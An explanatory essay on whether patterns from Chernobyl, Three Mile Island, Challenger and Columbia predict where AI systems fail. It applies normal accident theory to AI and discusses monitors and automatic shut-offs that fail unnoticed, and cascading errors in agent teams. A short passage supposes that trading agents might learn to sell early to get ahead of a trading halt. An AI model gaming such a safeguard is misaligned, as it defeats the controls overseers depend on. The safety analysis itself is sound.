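# Does the history of catastrophic technology failures predict where AI systems will fail?

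## What a failure pattern is and what it would mean for one to predict

Engineers, sociologists and psychologists have compared the records of technological disasters such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They have found recurring features, such as warnings that nobody acted on, or operators who could not see what state their machine was in. A failure pattern is a feature that researchers say recurs before or during failures of different technologies. Some researchers now hold that these patterns show where artificial intelligence (AI) systems will fail. To judge that claim, we need to know how investigators identify a pattern. Chernobyl is a useful case because the same international body gave two rather different explanations of it,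 six years apart.

### Chernobyl, explained twice

Chernobyl's fourth reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils in about 1,700 tubes running through a graphite core, and the steam drives turbines. On the night of 25 April 1986, the operators began a test to find out whether a turbine still spinning after they cut off its steam could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started.

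The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts of heat. Power fell to 30, and the operators could raise it only to about 200, by pulling nearly all the control rods out of the core. Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. The operators went ahead with the test anyway. At such low power, the RBMK's chain reaction ran faster as more of its cooling water turned to steam. The pumps slowed, more water boiled, power began to climb, and the operators triggered an emergency shutdown. Soviet experts calculated that power then reached a hundred times its normal full level within four seconds. Explosions tore the reactor open. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders had died by that September, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people.

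In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented their account of the Chernobyl accident at a review meeting in Vienna held by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, spent the following week writing the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. The group described the reactor's unstable physics at some length but concluded that the root cause was "to be found in the so-called 'human element'". It recommended better training, audits and making staff more aware of what could happen if they departed from procedure. Soviet officials were blunter, and Time's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* quoted one of them, Andronik Petrosyants, on "gross violations of operating regulations by the workers".

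INSAG withdrew several of these charges in its revised account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, IAEA, 1992). No rule had forbidden the operators to run the reactor below 700 megawatts; INSAG had based that claim on what Soviet experts told it in the week after the meeting. The operators had switched off the emergency core cooling as part of the test plan, with the chief engineer's permission. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have come when the turbines stopped, but normal procedure at low power required this. The shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor a little sooner, rather than saving it as INSAG had believed in 1986.

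The control rods explain that last reversal. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, a column of water stood beneath the graphite at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs some neutrons and graphite hardly any, so a rod being inserted first pushed out the water and briefly sped up the reaction. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this in 1983. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. INSAG now thought that the emergency shutdown had probably been decisive in the explosion. It put less blame on the operators and more on the reactor's design and on a poor "safety culture" among the managers, designers and regulators of Soviet nuclear power. It still faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot and for leaving too few rods in the core, which broke a rule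 whose safety purpose they only partly understood.

Some of this change came from new facts. The Soviet delegation had not disclosed the rod fault in Vienna, and INSAG said it would have written a different report had it known. But INSAG already knew in 1986 that the reactor could run away at low power, and it still chose to focus on the operators. In 1992 it shifted its focus to the people who had designed and licensed the reactor. Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, stops at the designers, who had departed from the safety rules of their day. An investigator could go on to ask why the regulator let them. The remedy depends on where the investigation stops. It might be to retrain the operators, rebuild the rods, make plants share their incidents, or protect the regulator from pressure to produce electricity.

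Investigators may also have reasons to stop early. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals had to reassure a frightened public that no such accident could happen at home, and they took up the Soviet emphasis on human error. The dispute continued after 1992. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, wrote in the same magazine that INSAG was still wrong about the state of the cooling water before the explosion. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and was hardly a neutral witness, but his objection was technical.

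### One accident or many

Root-cause analysis means tracing an accident back to the fault or decision without which it would not have happened. This helps people decide what to repair, but many faults and decisions can meet that definition. At Chernobyl, there would have been no explosion that night without the turbine experiment, and the same is true of the low power and perhaps of the graphite on the rods. INSAG, an IAEA group, also asked whether it really mattered "which shortcoming was the actual cause" if any of them could have led to the accident. A failed pump or a burst fuel tube could have set off the same accident, or one almost identical, so removing the actual trigger would have left the reactor nearly as dangerous as before.

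*The six Rs of why organisations fail to learn from a crisis*, a Cranfield University study of ten cases in public and private organisations, found that the root-cause techniques investigators use tend to focus on immediate, well-understood causes at the expense of wider ones.

Thematic analysis compares many accidents to find features that recur, whatever started each one. The analyst does not have to decide which fault was decisive. A recent example, Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, compares the investigations into twelve disasters, including a refinery explosion in Texas City, the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft and a fuel accident at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary. The engineering failures had little in common, but the analysts found strong similarities in the organisational and cultural causes behind them.

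### Turner and the incubation of disasters

The British sociologist Barry Turner founded this approach in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiry reports on 84 accidents and disasters in Britain over an eleven-year period. He started with the reports on the slide of colliery waste onto a school at Aberfan in 1966, the collision of a train with a heavy transporter at Hixon in 1968 and the Summerland leisure-centre fire of 1973. He used a method called grounded theory, in which the researcher builds categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. Turner read each report paragraph by paragraph and wrote a label on a card for each thing that seemed to need one. He then compared cards from different reports, revised the labels that fitted badly and looked for links between them.

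Turner found that disasters developed in a sequence. An organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, unnoticed or misunderstood. An incident then exposes the gap between the beliefs and the actual hazards, the disaster begins, rescuers improvise, and people revise their beliefs after the inquiry. The first three disasters Turner studied had all incubated for years. This led him to a conclusion about blame: with so many predisposing factors in place, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant" (quoted from his book in Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023, *Barry Turner*). INSAG's question about the actual cause, fourteen years later, suggests the same conclusion.

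Turner sorted the unnoticed events into four groups. Chernobyl happened eight years after his book appeared, and examples of all four are easy to find in INSAG's two reports on the accident.

| Why events go unnoticed, in Turner's account | A matching detail at Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| People hold wrong assumptions, or a lesser problem distracts them from a greater one | Staff treated the test as an electrical matter with no bearing on reactor safety |
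| Information is hard to handle in a complex situation | The instruments for working out how much control the rods still had stood 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure |
| Precautions are out of date, or people do not follow them | The reactor's design fell short of Soviet safety standards from the start |
| People are reluctant to fear the worst | When power would not come back to the planned level, the operators changed the test and carried on |

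There were also warnings before Chernobyl. In 1986 the Soviet experts told the IAEA meeting that RBMK reactors had run for 100 reactor-years (the operating years of all the reactors added together) without a precursor. INSAG later listed an accident at Leningrad in 1975, a fuel failure in another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 and the discovery at Ignalina. Chris Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* cites the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's summary of why, on Turner's view, organisations fail to use such information. Nobody may have it, somebody may have it without grasping its importance, or several people may hold pieces that no one puts together. Staff may keep bad news from senior managers, or the news may fit none of the organisation's categories. At Ignalina, people seem to have had the information without grasping its importance, since engineers widely believed that the conditions for the rod fault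 would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad because the information had not been passed on.

*Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) counts Chernobyl among the events that show the need for Turner's approach. His theory describes what went wrong there well, but the fit is weaker as a test of the theory, because the four groups are broad and a reader who already knows that a plant exploded will probably find something to put in each. Turner also relied on inquiry reports, whose writers knew the outcome and so were open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. He was aware of this danger and warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. *In the Footsteps of Turner* (Le Coze, 2021), a historical study of his method, points to other problems with grounded theory, including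 how firmly the categories connect to the data and how far the researcher is from the workplace.

### Why a lesson might carry

A pattern in British mines, railways and leisure centres is useful elsewhere only if other industries have something in common with them. In *Disasters as systems failures* (2005), the safety researchers Brian Toft and Simon Reynolds argue that disasters are failures of whole systems, including people and organisations, and different industries may well have those parts in common. They reject two popular ideas, that disasters are acts of God and that they are purely technical. If disasters were acts of God, nobody could learn from them. If they were purely technical, an engineering fix would be enough to prevent a repeat, and the lesson would apply only to machines of the same kind.

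In *General organisational learning*, Toft and Reynolds (2005) call this likeness organisational isomorphism and list it first among eight factors in learning that they drew from interviews. They distinguish four forms. Two incidents can look different but create the same hazardous situation. Separate organisations in one industry can run the same kind of plant, as Ignalina and Chernobyl did. Organisations in different industries can use the same component, material or procedure. One large organisation can have many units that work alike, so a failure in one can happen in the others. The shared component is perhaps the most relevant to AI, because companies in unrelated businesses often build their products on the same underlying model.

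People may not act on the lessons of an earlier failure, even when those lessons apply to their own systems. In the foreword to INSAG-7, the director general of the IAEA wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which concerned operator training, the study of operating experience and the design of controls. All three mattered at Chernobyl. Choularton (2001) argues that organisations learn from disasters but pick up superficial lessons much more readily than fundamental ones.

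### What counts as an AI system

The AI systems in this report are mostly software built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, predictions or decisions. A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent can also use software tools to run code, edit files, send messages or buy things, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. An agent's mistake can therefore change something in the world before a person has read it.

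A deployed AI system includes a model, the data fed into it, an interface, permissions, logs, the people who are meant to check the output and the company that decides how much checking to pay for. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also includes procurement, incentives and cultural beliefs. Its example of a failure is a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. The developers used past spending to measure how ill a patient was. Black patients spend less for equivalent conditions because of inequalities in American society, so the model underestimated their needs. No component had broken, but the hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so, was present from the moment the developers chose that measure.

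The wide boundary suits this case because tests of the model alone could easily have missed the problem. But if the system includes culture and incentives by definition, an investigator will find organisational faults in almost any AI failure, so finding them will prove less than it seems to.

### Three things "predict" can mean

The claim that failure patterns predict where AI systems will fail could mean that they predict which systems will fail, how they will fail, or how often and when. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

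To show that a pattern predicts which systems will fail, a researcher also has to look at systems that did not fail. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plants have a disaster, and that staff had ignored warnings at 9 of those 10. If staff had also ignored warnings at 891 of the 990 safe plants, then 9 of the 900 plants with the pattern failed. That is 1 per cent, the same as the rate for all plants (the base rate), so the pattern does not help to predict failure. If staff had ignored warnings at only 450 of the safe plants, then 9 of the 459 plants with the pattern failed, or about 2 per cent. That is twice the base rate, but 98 per cent of the plants with the pattern would still be fine. Turner's 84 reports can show how common a pattern is among failures but not among safe systems, because nobody holds a public inquiry into a plant where nothing happened. In a passage that Bills and colleagues reproduce,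 the American sociologist Charles Perrow complained that accident investigations in general examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. This problem is usually called selection on the outcome.

Records of failures alone can be good evidence for predicting how a system will fail. The prediction has to be written down beforehand and be specific enough to be wrong. "Poor communication" is too vague because it fits nearly every failure. The discovery at Ignalina was specific enough. Engineers knew in 1983 that inserting fully withdrawn rods could speed up the reaction, and three years later the conditions that made this dangerous appeared at Chernobyl "in almost every detail", as the IAEA group put it. Nobody could have used this knowledge to predict which of the fifteen RBMK reactors would explode, or in what year. It also came from studying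 that one reactor design. A failure pattern has the harder task of applying a description from one technology to another while keeping it precise enough to check. *Sources of technology failure*, a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, makes this kind of claim when it argues that executives who read four to six detailed case studies would know what kinds of failure to expect. Nobody could test that claim until the executives had written down their expectations.

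Estimating how often a technology will fail requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities to fail. Disasters are rare, so the failure counts are small and the estimates are poor. The Soviet experts cited roughly 100 reactor-years, in which one reactor was destroyed. By a standard statistical calculation, that record is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 18 reactor-years and one in about 4,000. Predicting when a failure will happen is even harder, because Turner's incubation period has no fixed length and an organisation in that period looks from the inside much like one that is doing well.

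A pattern can pass one of these tests and fail the others, and separating the tests makes some old disagreements look smaller. According to Bills and colleagues, Turner thought major disasters could be foreseen and prevented, while Perrow thought normal accidents (accidents that a system's structure makes inevitable in the long run) could be neither. But Perrow did predict which kinds of system would have such accidents, though he declined to say how or when. Turner described how disasters develop in organisations of almost any kind, but the reports he studied could not show how many other organisations had ignored their warnings and come to no harm.

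## The view that failure follows from how a system is built

Charles Perrow looked at how the parts of a technology fit together, whereas Turner traced disasters to what organisations failed to notice. Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them, and he called these accidents "normal" even though they may be rare. He developed the idea from the Three Mile Island accident, first in a paper for the presidential commission that investigated it, then in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and at full length in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

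### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor heated water in a sealed, pressurised loop. That water passed its heat to steam generators, which boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, kept the pressure in the loop steady.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked some valves in a water-purifying unit. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor's cooling loop grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let steam out. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. So far the plant had worked as designed, but radioactive decay in the fuel was still producing about 6 per cent of the earlier heat.

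The emergency pumps for the steam generators started, but valves on both of their lines were closed, most likely because nobody had reopened them after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes.

The relief valve did more damage. It should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room showed that its power had gone off, which should have closed it. The light was wired to the command sent to the valve, so it couldn't show whether the valve had actually closed.

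No instrument measured the water in the reactor core. The operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank above the core. This normally works because the core is full whenever the pressuriser holds water. But with the valve open, the pressure fell until water in the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure and might break the pipes. So when two emergency pumps began pouring in 1,000 gallons a minute, the operators shut one down and cut the other to less than 100. If they had left both running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience.

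The operators had other clues. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks and they were used to high readings. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The main coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam, and the operators turned them off to protect them. By the time someone closed a backup valve at 6.22 a.m., the top of the core was out of the water. More than half of the core melted. The reactor building held, and the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

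Perrow's theory rests on two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways its operators do not expect or see. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve made a gauge elsewhere in the loop misleading, and operators relying on that gauge deprived the core of water. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so one event quickly causes the next and leaves little time to intervene. According to Perrow, the steam generators in this reactor design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs.

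### The grid

Perrow's 1981 article used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. His 1984 book treated them as separate properties and placed technologies on a chart with one on each axis. A linear system is the opposite of a complex one: its parts affect each other in a visible and expected order.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
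| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains some of these placements. When part of a dam fails, the engineers can see what is happening even if they cannot stop it. In a university, many things affect each other unexpectedly, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term. The top right cell is the only one where people face an accident they do not understand and have no time to work out.

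Perrow called such events system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. In the far more common component failure accidents, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected path. According to the course review *Book Review Normal Accidents*, he estimated that about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 reports a year in American nuclear power described accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

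*Accidents, Normal* does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Perrow's claim is therefore narrower than its reputation. He said that in some systems a small share of accidents would remain even if everyone did their job well, not that all disasters come from complexity.

### Why better operators and managers would not be enough

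The presidential commission twice named inappropriate actions by the operators and their supervisors as the major cause of the accident. Perrow replied in his book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). His best evidence is what the experts believed at the time.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo circulated within the company for months, partly because some of its experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressuriser. The operators at Three Mile Island thus made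 a choice that some of the manufacturer's specialists would have defended. After the accident, the company sent out the new instructions. These proved dangerous when staff at another plant followed them a few months later, and the company moved back towards the old ones. In Perrow's view, the trouble was that operators have to decide about the pumps before they can know which kind of leak they have.

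Training has a similar limit. The industry trained operators for accidents with one main cause, because designers could plan for those. A plant with 1,000 valves has about 500,000 possible pairs of faulty valves and 166 million possible sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can rehearse them all to find the dangerous ones. Operators who face an unfamiliar accident interpret it as one they already know.

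Tight coupling requires managers to keep control central and drill responses, since there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires them to let people close to the equipment improvise. Perrow thought an organisation could hardly do both, though researchers who study hazardous organisations with good safety records disagree.

At least one person understood this interaction well in advance, which also counts against part of the theory. Perrow described normal accidents as incomprehensible when they occur and impossible to foresee. But an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American power company, had described this sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977, and Perrow himself called the description "remarkably prescient". Perrow's answer was that utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and only hindsight showed which warnings deserved attention.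 That is a fair reply, but it implies that foresight was limited by how much an organisation can read and act on, as well as by the physics of the reactor.

### Safeguards that add to the danger

Every safeguard is another part that can fail, and operators may not know how it will fail or may trust it too much. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement. The plant's owner had installed it after an earlier failure of the relief valve, so that operators could tell whether the valve was open. The accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan is a simpler example, though Perrow counted it as a component failure. A safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet as a precaution. One tore loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. The sheet did not appear on the blueprints.

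In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree with Perrow that backups can fail to protect a system. Challenger's booster joints had two rubber seals, and the managers who approved the launch relied on the second to hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too. Leveson and colleagues reject the conclusion that safety work always adds complexity, because engineers can often remove a hazard altogether, which may make the system simpler.

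### What Perrow advised giving up

Some systems, such as universities, can fail in baffling ways without killing thousands of people. Perrow therefore based his policy advice on a second chart, which compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of replacing it. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he thought were very dangerous and had affordable alternatives. He wanted to restrict some marine transport, as well as research on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have spliced together). He would have tolerated and improved chemical plants and air traffic control.

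Perrow put chemical plants in the top right cell of his first grid, along with nuclear plants, but gave milder advice about them because society would find them harder to replace. So he did not condemn a technology for its position in that cell alone. Redesign could also move a system out of the cell. For example, air traffic control became more loosely coupled when controllers introduced separation rules and narrow routes for aircraft.

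### From reactors to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas made an early and direct case for applying normal accident theory to AI, arguing that many AI systems might be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Their workings are opaque, so operators may fail to recognise and learn from a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). They also act fast, so a person who is supposed to step in may be too late. Monitors and automatic shut-offs add parts that can fail without anyone noticing, and they encourage people to trust the system too much.

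Maas argues that competition makes all this worse, because rivals gain from speed and may skimp on testing. His extreme case is a "flash war", in which opposing military systems escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. He allows for exceptions such as a biased program that advises on prison sentences, which does harm, but in a court process slow enough for people to find the errors. He therefore proposes reducing coupling or opacity where possible, limiting a system's speed outside the setting it was built for, sharing incident reports and keeping everyone from running the same design.

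The argument about speed carries over well from Perrow, but the one about opacity is less straightforward. Perrow was concerned with failures in different parts that combine, whereas a completely opaque model can do one isolated job whose errors don't spread to other parts. The theory applies when something else acts on the model's output. Maas also used "normal accident" more loosely than *Accidents, Normal* does, since his examples include Challenger.

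*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns the theory into a checklist that a developer can fill in before anything goes wrong. The developer lists everything the AI can affect, rather than looking for a root cause, and rates each item for coupling, complexity and the worst damage a malicious person could do with it. Four more ratings cover whether people could step in: how long an output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often someone looks, and how easily they could correct a fault. Rules then link the ratings to safeguards. For example, a system needs a monitor if its effects follow almost at once and nobody is watching closely, and it needs a backup that does not use AI if it cannot be switched off or easily corrected.

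Williams and Yampolskiy's own examples show how hard this is. They put the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at about $200, but a footnote describes a similar machine that caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics. They gave their highest rating for accident risk to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, but they already knew how it had failed. Tay's failure was also nothing like Three Mile Island, because hostile users fed one program bad material and the result was obvious to anyone who read it.

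### Systems of many agents

Groups of AI agents that pass work to each other fit Perrow's theory better than a single chatbot does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent makes an error, the next accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often grow at each step. These failures are more likely when agents hand over work in ordinary language instead of a fixed format, and when no agent checks the result against the original goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research arguing that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system, even without an attacker.

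*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises the most substantial data, which come from Cemri and colleagues (2025). They annotated more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven popular software frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure, including poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. They concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, as Perrow would have expected. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion needs testing again. A catalogue of failures also cannot show that complex teams fail more often than simple ones.

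*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus among agents as the remedy. Perrow's theory gives a reason for caution, because agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists this kind of similarity as a risk under the heading "strong coupling".

Perrow used "coupling" to mean a lack of slack, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy use it mainly to mean how densely the parts are connected. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* also includes how alike the agents are. Ten copies of one model that exchange a single message a day, with a person reading each message, would be strongly coupled by this last definition but loosely coupled by Perrow's.

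### Four deployments on the grid

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment has to say which interactions matter. The placements below use Perrow's definition of coupling and assume a typical setup for each system.

| Deployment | Place on the grid | What the theory leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Linear, loose | Frequent small errors that users understand and can undo |
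| Document summariser | Linear, loose | Omissions and mistakes that a reader can check against the original |
| Group of trading agents | Complex, tight | Rare, sudden losses, possibly with no single agent at fault |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Complex, fairly tight | Rare outages in which several ordinary faults combine and confuse the people responding |

A good message that the spam filter catches will usually wait in the junk folder until someone looks for it. If the filter deletes messages immediately, that slack disappears. The summariser is more opaque than the filter, since nobody can easily say why a language model left out a clause, but this does not make it complex in Perrow's sense while a person reads the summary alongside the document. If an insurer fed the summaries straight into a program that approves claims, the same model with the same error rate would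 be more tightly coupled, and the insurer could pay a claim because of a missing clause before anyone had read the contract.

Trading agents affect each other through prices. When one agent sells and the price falls, others treat the fall as a reason to sell, so the group can produce a crash even though each agent follows its rules correctly. Williams and Yampolskiy use automated trading as their example of a system that can go from seeming normal to catastrophe before its operators notice. An exchange can add slack by halting trade after a sharp fall. In Perrow's view, the halt is also a new part of the system, and agents might learn to sell early to get out before trading stops.

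The coding agent most resembles Three Mile Island. Suppose it changes a setting shared by several services, and its tool returns a message that the command succeeded. Like the light in the control room, the message may show only that the system accepted the command. If the change has also interrupted the monitoring data, the agent and its supervisors will see no errors and may think the change worked. How tightly the system is coupled depends largely on the agent's permissions. An agent that works on a copy and waits for a person to approve each change is much more loosely coupled than one that can delete a live database.

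Two careful people could still place these systems differently. Leveson and colleagues raised this objection to Perrow's original grid, which gave each industry a single position even though designs within it vary. They say, for instance, that spacecraft designers deliberately build in slack, though Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled. In a footnote they reproduce, Perrow conceded that he might have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. The same could happen here, because anyone who places trading agents in the top right cell has probably heard of past market crashes.

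Complexity also depends partly on the observer. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a process that baffles a new operator may seem linear to an experienced one. A company could judge complexity with less guesswork by recording facts before deployment, such as how many seconds pass between an agent's action and its first irreversible effect, and which other systems read the data the agent changes.

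## The view that failure follows from organisations under pressure

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 falls outside Perrow's theory, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan spent almost ten years finding out why competent people made them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributed the mistakes to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it. Researchers who take this view look for the causes of disaster in budgets, schedules and chains of command, and some believe AI companies now work under similar conditions.

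### Challenger, flight by flight

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, the second as a backup. The designers expected no damage to either ring.

When a ring first came back damaged, the engineers worked out that the backup would hold if the first ring failed and recommended flying again. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls this the critical decision because it gave them a standard for judging later damage. After that, whenever they found new damage, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle returned safely, they had a precedent for accepting a little more. The engineers who eventually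 opposed the Challenger launch had made the earlier recommendations to fly.

The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. After a flight with damage, the engineers might find lint on a ring, fix the problem and then see several flights return undamaged. In January 1985 a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of about 20°F (−7°C) and returned with the worst damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold, but they knew of other possible causes and thought Florida unlikely to have such weather again, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data. By the middle of 1985 every flight came back with eroded rings. The engineers had begun positioning the rings in a way that made erosion more likely, so they took each case as a sign that they understood the joint.

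NASA's finances made it hard to stop and investigate. The agency had won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that frequent flights would largely pay for it, and staff knew without being told that the schedule mattered. The reviews before each launch did not help much either. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the lowest level of review involved thick packs of charts and day-long arguments, while the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation is arranged hides how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing it.

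### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted that the next morning's launch would be the coldest yet. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. They had prepared their charts in a hurry, and the evidence in them was inconsistent. Some data suggested that the rings would hold at 30°F, while other data showed problems at 75°F. Thiokol had used some of the same charts in earlier presentations to recommend launching.

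The managers at Marshall attacked the argument. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. The engineers had no new data. Four Thiokol managers overruled them and recommended the launch. When someone at Marshall asked whether anybody had anything to add, nobody spoke. People in Alabama and Florida had expected Thiokol to keep opposing the launch and did not know that its engineers still objected. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

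Engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe, but this time managers asked them "to prove that it was unsafe to fly", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). They could not, because they had no test data on the effect of cold. Engineers had realised in 1985 that they needed these data, but the work had remained a low priority. Because they had accepted the damage, the engineers lacked the evidence they now needed to stop a launch.

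Vaughan compared NASA's procedures with the three most controversial violations identified by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, and found that managers had followed the rules in each case. The commission had called the launch decision "flawed", and much of the press had concluded that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan began with the same belief, since she was looking for a case of misconduct.

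For example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985, and the project manager waived it before every later flight. Commission members thought he had ignored the constraint, but at NASA a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found that the charts for other parts of the shuttle used the same words, because a NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whatever risk remained.

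Vaughan's evidence is unusually good. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, many of which staff had written before they knew the outcome. The commission had heard from only seven of the fifteen working engineers on the call, and all seven had opposed the launch. She also points out that if the managers had believed the morning was too dangerous, they could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

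But people can follow every rule and still choose badly. NASA's rule that engineers must support their recommendations with numbers made much more sense for a decision to fly than for a decision to wait, and somebody on the call could have said so. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly, told Vaughan that her account made the participants "sound like puppets". The Columbia board took a middle position, explaining decisions by their setting while still holding individuals responsible for them.

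### The same agency, seventeen years later

In January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. The designers had not expected foam to strike the shuttle, but cameras had recorded foam coming off the same area of the tank on about one flight in ten. NASA had come to see the resulting damage as a maintenance issue. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers classified the event as less serious than similar earlier ones, and they postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

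Engineers wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled an early request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and they told the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. This meant the team had to prove that the strike was dangerous without the images that might have helped prove it.

The Challenger participants had a few hours and followed a strict procedure, whereas engineers at several NASA centres discussed Columbia for days in loose groups. In both cases, managers judged the new event by years of decisions that had classed similar damage as harmless. This suggests that a better-run meeting would not have been enough to change either decision.

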